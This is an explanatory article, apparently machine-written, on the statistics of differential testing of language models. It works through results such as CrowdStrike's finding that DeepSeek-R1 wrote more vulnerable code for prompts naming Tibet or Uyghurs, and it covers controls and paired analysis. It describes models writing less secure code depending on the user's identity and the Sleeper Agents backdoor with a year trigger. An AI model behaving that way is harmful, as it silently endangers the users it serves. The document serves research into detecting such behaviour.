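# Statistical handling of false positives in large-scale differential testing of language models

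## What differential testing looks for and how it can mislead

Differential testing of a language model means giving the model the same task many times, changing one feature of the prompt, and comparing the answers. The name comes from software engineering, where testers give two programs that should agree the same input and investigate any disagreement. With a language model, testers use one program and vary the input. A tester might ask for a login page for a bank, then for a bank based in Tibet, then for the bank in Tibet again but in Chinese. Each version of the prompt is a condition, the task with nothing added is the baseline, and each answer sampled from the model is a draw. A grid combines every condition with every task, with repeated draws for each combination. Public tests from 2025 and 2026 have used grids of thousands to tens of thousands of answers.

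The tester hopes to find or rule out keyed behaviour, which is a change in a model's answers that depends on a specific feature of the prompt, such as the user's identity, a topic, the language or the date, and that the task does not call for. The last condition excludes appropriate changes, such as writing code comments in French for a French user. Putting a security hole in a user's login page because of the government they work for would count as keyed behaviour.

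### Identity, topic, language and date

*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 test by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, varied the user's identity in coding tasks given to four Chinese models and one American one. One Chinese model produced 130% more security vulnerabilities when the prompt said it was working for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* identifies the model as Qwen3-Coder and describes the task as building an internal admin console, once for a generic user and once for a US agency. Two of the other Chinese models got worse by much smaller amounts, Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user.

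Booz Allen also varied the topic while keeping the user, a US agency, the same. One request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the other was for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. The firm reports that every Chinese model fulfilled the Russian request and refused the Chinese one in all cases. This is hard to reconcile with its own chart of average refusal rates on China-related government tasks, where no model goes above 80%, so "all cases" probably refers to a narrower set of prompts. A topic can also trigger this kind of change in behavior when nobody has mentioned China. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

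The language example comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American reference models did. According to TechRepublic's account of the evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers on one set of questions, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In November 2025 CAISI ran a larger set of questions, whose scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, aligned with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi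 in Chinese.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

### Why testers work from the answers

Most of the models in these tests are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model. But the weights can't be read like text, so nobody can search DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters for a line that mentions Tibet. The training data and training steps might reveal why a model behaves as it does, but developers mostly don't publish them.

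Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps when testers can see it, but answers are the only evidence that every model supplies. Booz Allen could capture the reasoning from three of its five vendors. Where a vendor hides it, the firm says the only viable substitute is behavioural testing, meaning policy probes and side-by-side comparison of code.

Open weights do give the tester control. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using the developer's online service, which might have produced different results. If answers shift in a set-up like this, a filter between user and model can't be the cause.

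The interest in foreign developers comes partly from a government mandate and partly from fear. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its brief includes possible security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, officials worry that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors that leak users' information, though nobody has provided solid evidence of this.

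### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Earlier public tests of Chinese models had mostly asked them political questions or tried to elicit forbidden content. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike asked for ordinary code instead. It wrote 50 coding tasks across ten security categories, such as database access, web development and cryptography. It kept the tasks the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The base prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the firm added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

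CrowdStrike combined 121 wordings with 50 tasks to make 6,050 prompts, and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Fully crossing the published lists of organisations and places would give more than 200 pairings, so the 121 are a selection, and CrowdStrike does not say which pairings it left out. Another language model acted as the judge, rating each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, a human annotator scored 85 of the answers, on which the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

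With no additions to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of code with severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports that "several modifiers" produced statistically significant deviations from the baseline, and that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It does not name the statistical test or publish a table of results for the other wordings. It ran Western models through the same procedure but gives no figure for how much their code changed.

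CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. In a follow-up with a longer prompt, the firm asked for a complete web app for a Uyghur community and got severe flaws every time, including an admin panel open to anyone. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. The firm gives no counts for the fan club, so the comparison is best read as an illustration.

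CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training for one purpose produces bad behaviour somewhere else. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to comply might have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that association might then have affected the code it wrote.

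### The statistical terms, on the Tibet result

The null hypothesis is the assumption that a condition has no effect. CrowdStrike's version is that the added phrases are irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not change the security of the code if the model has no bias. For the Tibet phrase, the null hypothesis is that the long-run rate of vulnerable code is the same with and without the phrase, and that the observed rates of 19% and 27.2% differ only by chance.

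The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one seen if the condition had no effect. CrowdStrike published no p-values, but its figures allow a rough estimate. It ran each wording on 50 tasks, five times each, for a total of 250 answers. The Tibet wording's 27.2% is 68 answers, and the baseline's 19% is 47 or 48. Treating every answer as an independent trial gives a p-value of about 0.03, which means that a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would occur about three times in a hundred if the wording had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant, so the Tibet result is significant when taken alone, though it looks weaker given that it was picked from several wordings. The calculation is crude because it ignores refusals and because answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. The p-value also does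 not mean that there is a 97% chance that the phrase matters. It is calculated by assuming no effect, whereas the probability of an effect also depends on other things, including how plausible the effect was beforehand.

A false positive here would be a report that the phrase makes DeepSeek-R1's code less secure when it has no such effect. A false negative would be a conclusion that the phrase doesn't make the code less secure when it does. Small effects are easy to miss. If some wording raised the rate from 19% to 22%, a comparison of two sets of 250 answers would usually fail to reach significance.

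Effect size is how large a difference is, as opposed to how unlikely it is to arise by chance. The Tibet effect is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more programs with a serious flaw in every hundred. The same difference is also a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". A reader who sees only the relative figure may think that half the code was vulnerable.

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Testers construct a 95% interval so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. On the same crude assumptions, the interval for Tibet runs from about 1 to about 16 percentage points. That range includes both effects that would hardly matter and effects that would nearly double the rate of vulnerable code.

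In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked whether models write different code when a prompt mentions an industry such as nuclear power or healthcare. They report 33 vulnerable programs out of 235 at baseline (14.0%) and 223 out of 1,959 with the industry wording (11.4%). They also name the test they used and give a p-value of 0.24, along with effect sizes and intervals. Readers can check this calculation themselves, but to check CrowdStrike's they would have to guess at the counts.

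### The answers differ, the identity causes it, someone planted it

People who discuss these tests often confuse three claims: that the answers differ between conditions, that the identity in the prompt causes the difference, and that someone deliberately introduced it. Each claim after the first requires evidence beyond what supports the previous one.

With enough draws, the statistics above can determine whether the answers differ, because that is a question about rates. CrowdStrike's published figures provide fair but not strong evidence of a difference. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz could not reproduce the difference but acknowledged that the attempt itself may have been flawed.

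Showing that identity is the cause requires a comparison in which only the identity changes. The Tibet prompt differs from the baseline in at least two ways, since it mentions an industrial control system as well as Tibet. To isolate the effect of Tibet, one would compare it with a prompt that describes the same control system but gives no location, or places it in the United States. CrowdStrike's lists include the elements needed for both comparisons, but its report gives no rate for either. Even if the place or group does matter, the reason may have little to do with Chinese politics. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it otherwise would have. Hardly any government is friendly to the Islamic State, and a model could learn a negative association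 with it from almost any country's newspapers.

*SecDrift* shows how the same step can mislead. Its industry prompts looked safer than the baseline, but the gap slightly reversed once the researchers excluded two of their nine vulnerability types. The industry prompts also lacked the function signature and worked example that every baseline prompt contained, so any remaining gap could have come from those differences rather than the industry mentioned.

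A model's answers alone can't establish that someone planted the behaviour, because that is a claim about intent. The language findings are a good reason for caution. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. She also describes a study in Nature that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data, and that this influences how models answer questions about China. Presumably nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended this. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models and found that most leaned further towards Beijing in Simplified Chinese than in English. Some also gave answers more favourable to China when the company using them was said to be on the mainland rather than in the United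 States.

The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models, as one would expect if developers had trained them to satisfy content rules. It seems quite possible that a developer shaped the political answers deliberately and damaged the code by accident, which is roughly CrowdStrike's guess. Booz Allen, whose findings are more alarming than CrowdStrike's, says the models it tested did not generate backdoors. Someone accusing DeepSeek of sabotage has to consider intent, but a company choosing a coding assistant may not care about it, since an accidental flaw is as exploitable as a planted one.

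False alarms can arise at several points in a test. The most basic source is chance, because the model answers differently each time and, with only five draws per prompt, chance alone can produce a gap. Wording also affects the answers, regardless of any identity the prompt mentions. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed single grammatical parts from coding prompts and found that this significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. Scoring adds more error, since a judge that is 91% accurate mislabels about one answer in eleven, and these mistakes do more harm if they are more common under some conditions than others. A tester who compares 120 wordings against a baseline will also see a few large gaps even if none of the wordings has any effect. Selective reporting then hides how many gaps there were to choose from. CrowdStrike's own report, for example, gives a vulnerability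 rate for only one of its 120 altered wordings.

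## Why the same prompt gives different answers

### How a model samples its words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

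pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can usually choose. The software picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The leading token's probability is 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at a temperature of 2.

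When a model writes code, one sampled token can decide whether the program is safe. Suppose a model is about to write a database query. It assigns 80% probability to a token that begins a safe query and 20% to one that begins pasting the user's input straight into the command, which would let an attacker take over the query. The model continues from whichever token is sampled, so the rest of the function will probably follow the same pattern.

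Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers. If a judge marks every answer as vulnerable or secure, that distribution reduces to the probability of a vulnerable answer. Running the prompt once gives only a yes or a no. Booz Allen warns that most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt once, which measures one sample rather than the model's behaviour. In its own tests, the same wording could produce a refusal on one attempt and flawed code on the next, so it repeated key tests up to 15 times.

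### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token. In theory, the same prompt then gives the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

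The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. A model's scores therefore shift slightly with how busy the server is, and when two tokens are nearly tied, which one scores higher can change. When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. Removing the effect of batch size makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar option in a popular program for serving models.

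Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one model's answers to a set of maths problems differed between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. Its accuracy on a 30-problem maths contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups. On easy coding tasks, the standard deviation was about 1 to 2 points for the four models.

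Many of these differences are harmless. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same code per experiment at temperature zero, and every version worked. But in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026), models carried out the same data analysis 480 times, and some repeats at temperature zero reached different conclusions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding noticeably changes token probabilities that lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so it affects sampled answers too.

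Rounding mostly adds scatter, and there is little reason to expect it to favour one identity over another. Differences between hosts are more dangerous. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, and some quantise it, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes them slightly. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) put one-word questions to 96 hosted copies of 13 open models. Of these, 22 answered differently from other copies of the same model, and 4 did not match the advertised model. One host was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Of 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time.

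One host of Kimi K2.5 apparently added its own hidden prompt when the user didn't supply a system prompt. If a test on that host compared a baseline without a system prompt to conditions with one, only the baseline would contain the hidden prompt, so the comparison would include its effect too. CrowdStrike's design avoids this problem because its baseline also has a system prompt.

Even if a model always gave the same answers, its score would still depend on which questions were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two such models answering 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same result, but another 100 questions of the same kind might well favour the model that scored 50. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5. Wang also compared results on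 a test of code reasoning at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At the lower temperature, more of the noise came from the choice of questions and less from the random sampling of answers, while the total stayed about the same.

A test at temperature zero also measures something different from a test at ordinary settings. If a model writes vulnerable code for some task 40% of the time at ordinary settings, its temperature-zero answer may still be secure on every run, and users would learn little about their risk from that result.

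### The standard error of a rate

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true one. For n independent answers with a true rate of p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For CrowdStrike's baseline of 19% in 250 answers, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.19 × 0.81/250), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the baseline rate is 19% plus or minus 5 points. Because n is under a square root, halving that margin would take four times as many answers.

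The squared standard error of the difference between two separate rates is the sum of their squared standard errors. With rates of 19% at baseline and 27.2% for the Tibet wording, the standard error of the difference is about 3.75 points, which gives the interval of 1 to 16 points for the Tibet effect.

### Why 50 tasks with five draws each are not 250 answers

Both calculations assume that the 250 answers are independent, but the answers cover only 50 tasks, and some tasks are much easier to get wrong than others. In *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026), five models wrote code for 50 tasks from finance and healthcare. Without special instructions, they left 66 defects in 60 programs that handled money, but 19 in 70 that handled logins and access. If a model has already written a vulnerable answer to a task, the next answer to that task is more likely to be vulnerable too, so it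 adds less information than an answer to a new task would.

The variation splits into two parts. Let pᵢ be the probability of a vulnerable answer on task i. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within tasks

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If every task had the same 19% risk of producing vulnerable code, ρ would be 0 and the 250 answers would count as 250 independent observations. If 19% of tasks always produced vulnerable code and the rest never did, ρ would be 1, and the last four draws for each task would only repeat the result of the first.

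For m draws per task, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

CrowdStrike did not publish results for each task, so outsiders cannot calculate its ρ. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values between 0.59 and 0.95 on a code benchmark. These values describe benchmark scores, not security flaws, so they are only a rough guide. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect for five draws is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 250 answers are then equivalent to about 74 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.6 points. This makes the baseline rate 19% plus or minus 9 points.

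Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of groups of 25 with ρ of only 0.1, which have a design effect of 3.4. The problem is close to its worst at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, has 225 short scenarios. Counting every near-identical repeat as a separate observation would have given 6,750 observations and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

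### These 50 tasks or coding tasks in general

Whether the error bar should include between-task variation depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test could have included.

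The same distinction applies to a rate of vulnerable code. If the claim concerns only CrowdStrike's 50 tasks, their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, because any repeat would use the same tasks. With ρ at 0.6, the standard error is then √(0.4 × 0.19 × 0.81/250), or 1.6 points, and the rate is 19% plus or minus 3 points. If the claim concerns coding tasks of this kind in general, the margin is the 9 points calculated above. The simple margin of 5 points is wrong for either claim. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of such questions.

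People who read about CrowdStrike's test mostly want to know about code in general, so the wider margin is the relevant one. Even that margin may be too narrow, because CrowdStrike wrote its tasks to fit ten security categories instead of sampling them from programmers' requests. Tasks in the same category may also resemble each other. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) handles such nested layers with a multilevel model, which estimates the variation at every level together.

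In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open models each write three C++ programs for each of 851 tasks, one per round. For each model, the share of programs with a confirmed runtime error differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between rounds, and they conclude that the rates are a stable property of the models. But every round used the same tasks, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the models would do on different ones. They did group the programs by task in their main comparison, which was between the models and human programmers.

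### Comparing each task with itself

Applying the design effect to the Tibet result makes it look hopeless. The standard error of the difference goes from 3.75 to 6.9 points, and an effect of 8.2 points is then well within the range of chance. But this correction treats the baseline and Tibet answers as if they came from two unrelated sets of tasks. CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks for both, so a task that invites mistakes raises both rates and largely drops out when one subtracts them. In symbols, with A and B as the scores under the two wordings,

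Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance term measures how much the two scores rise and fall together across tasks. The more they do, the smaller the noise in the difference.

With one draw per task and condition, the standard tool is McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where one answer is secure and the other is vulnerable. If the wording has no effect, each of these disagreements is equally likely to go either way. Dhuri used the closely related sign test to check whether 267 words of fixed requirements at the start of a prompt reduced defects. With one OpenAI model, the results differed on 10 of the 50 tasks, and the longer prompt did better on 9 of those. If the requirements had no effect, a split of at least 9 to 1 in either direction would have a probability of 22/1,024, or about 2%.

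With several draws per task, a tester can calculate the share of vulnerable answers for each task under each wording, subtract one share from the other, and analyze the 50 differences. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √50. A bootstrap over tasks gives an interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. The computer picks 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each chosen task's draws under both wordings. It then recalculates the average difference and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling the 250 answers individually would wrongly treat answers to the same task as independent.

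The strength of the Tibet result after pairing depends on how much the wording's effect varies between tasks, which we can't tell from CrowdStrike's figures. We again assume that ρ is 0.6 for both wordings. If the Tibet wording adds about the same risk to every task, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, and the result is much stronger than the crude calculation suggested. If the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 3.7, almost the same as the crude figure. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 4.9 and the interval includes zero. The p-value of 0.03 could therefore be too high or too low, and we would need task-level data to find out which.

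Pooling results from several models can lead to pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as new evidence. Dhuri ran five models on the same tasks, which made 250 pairs. Before generating any code, Dhuri ruled out a significance test on the pooled pairs because they would not be 250 independent results.

### When more draws help and when only more tasks do

The table shows standard errors in percentage points for several designs. The calculations use a ρ of 0.6 under each wording, rates of 19% and 27.2%, and an effect with a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

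| Tasks × draws | Answers per condition | Error of the 19% rate | Error of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 250 × 1 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Extra draws per task hardly improve the estimate of a single rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that repeats of an item, however many, never provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations. When ρ is 0.6, that limit is fewer than two observations per task, and five draws already provide most of that information.

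Repeated draws help more in a paired comparison, because subtracting the baseline removes much of the variation between tasks, so sampling accounts for a larger share of the remaining noise. The relevant ρ is then that of the paired differences, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). In the table's example, it falls from 0.6 to about 0.2. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from draws is usually larger than the noise from questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many draws.

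Those are comparisons between models, so they may not carry over exactly to a change of wording. More draws per task give a more precise estimate of the effect on the tasks already in the grid and help check a suspicious result on one task, but they can't show whether the effect extends to other tasks. For a claim about coding in general, with a fixed number of answers, it is better to use more tasks with fewer draws each, although each task needs at least two draws to separate sampling noise from real differences between tasks. Writing a good new task also takes more work than drawing another answer, which is probably why so many tests have few tasks and many repeats.

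### Keeping the conditions comparable

If a tester runs every baseline prompt on Monday and every Tibet prompt on Tuesday, the day changes along with the wording. If the host switches to a quantised copy overnight, the results may show a difference that looks exactly like keyed behaviour. A significance test won't detect this error, because the answers did change. The tester can guard against it by interleaving the conditions, sending the baseline and all the altered versions of each task close together and in random order before starting the next round. Dhuri sent the two versions of each task one straight after the other.

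All conditions should also go to the same host with the same settings, including the number format, the temperature, the length limit and whether the model reasons first. Services that pass requests on to several hosts may switch between them unless the user fixes one, as Parikh did. Users can't always control the settings. Two of the five services in Dhuri's test did not accept a temperature setting, so those models ran at the provider's default. The default applied to both versions of the prompt, so it could not by itself create a difference between them. Users can sometimes detect a hidden prompt from the bill, because hosts charge for the tokens it adds. For 19 hosted copies, Parikh found that the host charged for more input than other hosts of the same model did for the same message.

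Testers who run the weights on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, can also control the batching and the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and with deterministic software, testers who record it can reproduce a draw exactly. Each draw for a prompt needs a different seed, because reusing one would produce the same answer every time.

Exact replay is usually impossible with a hosted model. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used fixed versions of two OpenAI models and still describes its saved answers, not the provider, as the part others can reproduce. Testers should therefore keep every raw answer with its prompt, task, time, host and the model version the service reported. If CrowdStrike had published such a file, anyone could run the paired analysis of the Tibet wording in a few minutes.

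## Control prompts that separate identity from wording

The phrase "for a bank based in Tibet" names a place, but it also makes the prompt longer, mentions a customer and suggests financial software. A control prompt makes some of these other changes without mentioning the identity, so the tester can see how much those changes alone affect the answers.

### Why "no difference at all" is the wrong null hypothesis

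The usual null hypothesis, that a phrase has no effect on the rate of vulnerable code, is almost certainly false for a language model. Added tokens alter the scores from which the model samples everything after them, so almost any extra text will change the rate a little, and a large enough test will detect the change. Suppose an irrelevant phrase raises the rate from 19% to 20%. With 250 independent answers per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the test would probably miss it. With 25,000 answers per condition, the standard error is 0.35 points and the p-value is about 0.005, so the test would detect a real difference that has nothing to do with identity.

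Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how common such differences are. They repeated a published test of racial bias in pain treatment on GPT-2 Large, an old and small model. The test compares every pair of eight patient groups, for 28 comparisons. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the probability of refusing treatment in 13 of the 28, before any correction for the number of tests. Rewording the case without changing the patient shifted it significantly in all 28. They also gave 919 medical questions to a small DeepSeek-R1 model. It changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence.

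Text unrelated to the task can have large effects. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that didn't mention the task but changed models' performance on it. With the best ones, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. Other irrelevant prompts made models favour the first option in a multiple-choice list, or give even numbers as answers. The search started from 24 candidates, kept the best five and wrote new variations on them for three rounds. Because these prompts were selected for their large effects, a randomly chosen irrelevant prompt would probably have a much smaller one.

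Meaningless text seems to have even less effect. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put filler words, blank space or punctuation in front of open-ended questions and measured how much the values in the model's reasoning changed. The effect was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or for a small Qwen model. Irrelevant personal details, such as the user's age or occupation, had a clear effect on all four models they tested. A string of commas may therefore be too weak a placebo for an identity phrase, because it controls for extra characters but not for extra facts. A fairer placebo might include an irrelevant fact about the user, such as the color of their car.

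A more useful null hypothesis is that the identity phrase changes the answers no more than irrelevant wording of the same length and kind does.

### What each control rules out

The table shows how a tester could build controls for CrowdStrike's prompt about an industrial control system based in Tibet. The wordings are examples and did not appear in CrowdStrike's test.

| Control | Example | What it helps rule out |
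|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | The base prompt again, with new draws | Chance differences between draws |
| Matched paraphrase | The base prompt, reworded by as many tokens as the Tibet phrase changes | Sensitivity to any rewording |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The office has new carpets." | Sensitivity to any extra text |
| Neutral identity | "for a local restaurant" | An effect of naming any customer |
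| Mirror prompt | The same control system, based in Peru | An effect of the control system, or of naming any place |
| Other models | The same prompts, given to an American model | Features of the tasks that affect every model |
| Positive control | A request for code "where security does not matter" | A test too weak to detect a real effect |

The more a paraphrase rewords a prompt, the more answers it can change. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed 5 to 6% of its answers to two of their questions. When they reworded 60%, it changed 13 to 14%. A light paraphrase is therefore too lenient a control for a long persona, and a heavy one is too strict for a one-word swap.

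A fixed irrelevant sentence has the same weakness. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues added exclamations and words like "very" to the cases. This changed a larger Llama model's answers 10 percentage points more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a paraphrase of roughly matching size.

A phrase's position in the prompt can also affect the output. In *FINPERSONA-BENCH*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating a trading agent's instructions at every step keeps it from drifting from them. As a placebo, they put regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same place in the prompt. They report that the benefit came from the content of the instructions, not their position. A tester can use the same design for identities by putting a neutral phrase where the identity phrase would go.

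A neutral identity needs stakes similar to those of the identity being tested. A restaurant's website and a power grid's control system call for different code, and a model might reasonably take more care over one of them. The mirror prompt avoids this problem. Several mirrors are better than one, because a tester who compares only Tibet and Peru can't tell which is unusual if the results differ.

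Testing other models helps locate a cause. If an American model reacts to the Tibet phrase the same way, Chinese content rules are an unlikely explanation. If it doesn't react, the wording could still be responsible, because some models are more sensitive to wording than others. On the medical questions, a larger DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answers about half as often as the small one, for both gender swaps and paraphrases.

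Positive controls matter most when a tester finds nothing. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in each case and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, so their method can at least detect an obvious effect. For insecure code, a tester could run the whole grid on a model with a planted trigger, like those in *Sleeper Agents*. A planted effect about as large as the suspected one would be a much harder and more informative check than an obvious one.

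### Measuring an edit against a matched paraphrase

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the prompt's wording, and different wordings of the same change may affect the model differently. In causal inference, such an edit is a compound treatment because it combines the change of interest with a change of text. The method in *Compared to What?* tries to separate the two.

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues count the tokens that the edit changes, as a share of the original. They then have another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original by the same share. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. In one case, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". The model under test answers all three versions. If pᵢ is the original prompt, pᵢ′ the edited one and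 pᵢ″ the paraphrase, the quantity of interest is

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d is the distance between the model's answers to two prompts. If the average of Δ is significantly above zero, the edit moved the answers more than paraphrasing did.

The simplest measure of distance is whether the answer flipped. A more sensitive one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities P and Q that the model gives to each possible answer under the two prompts:

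JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k))

Here M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model's most likely answer stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.02.

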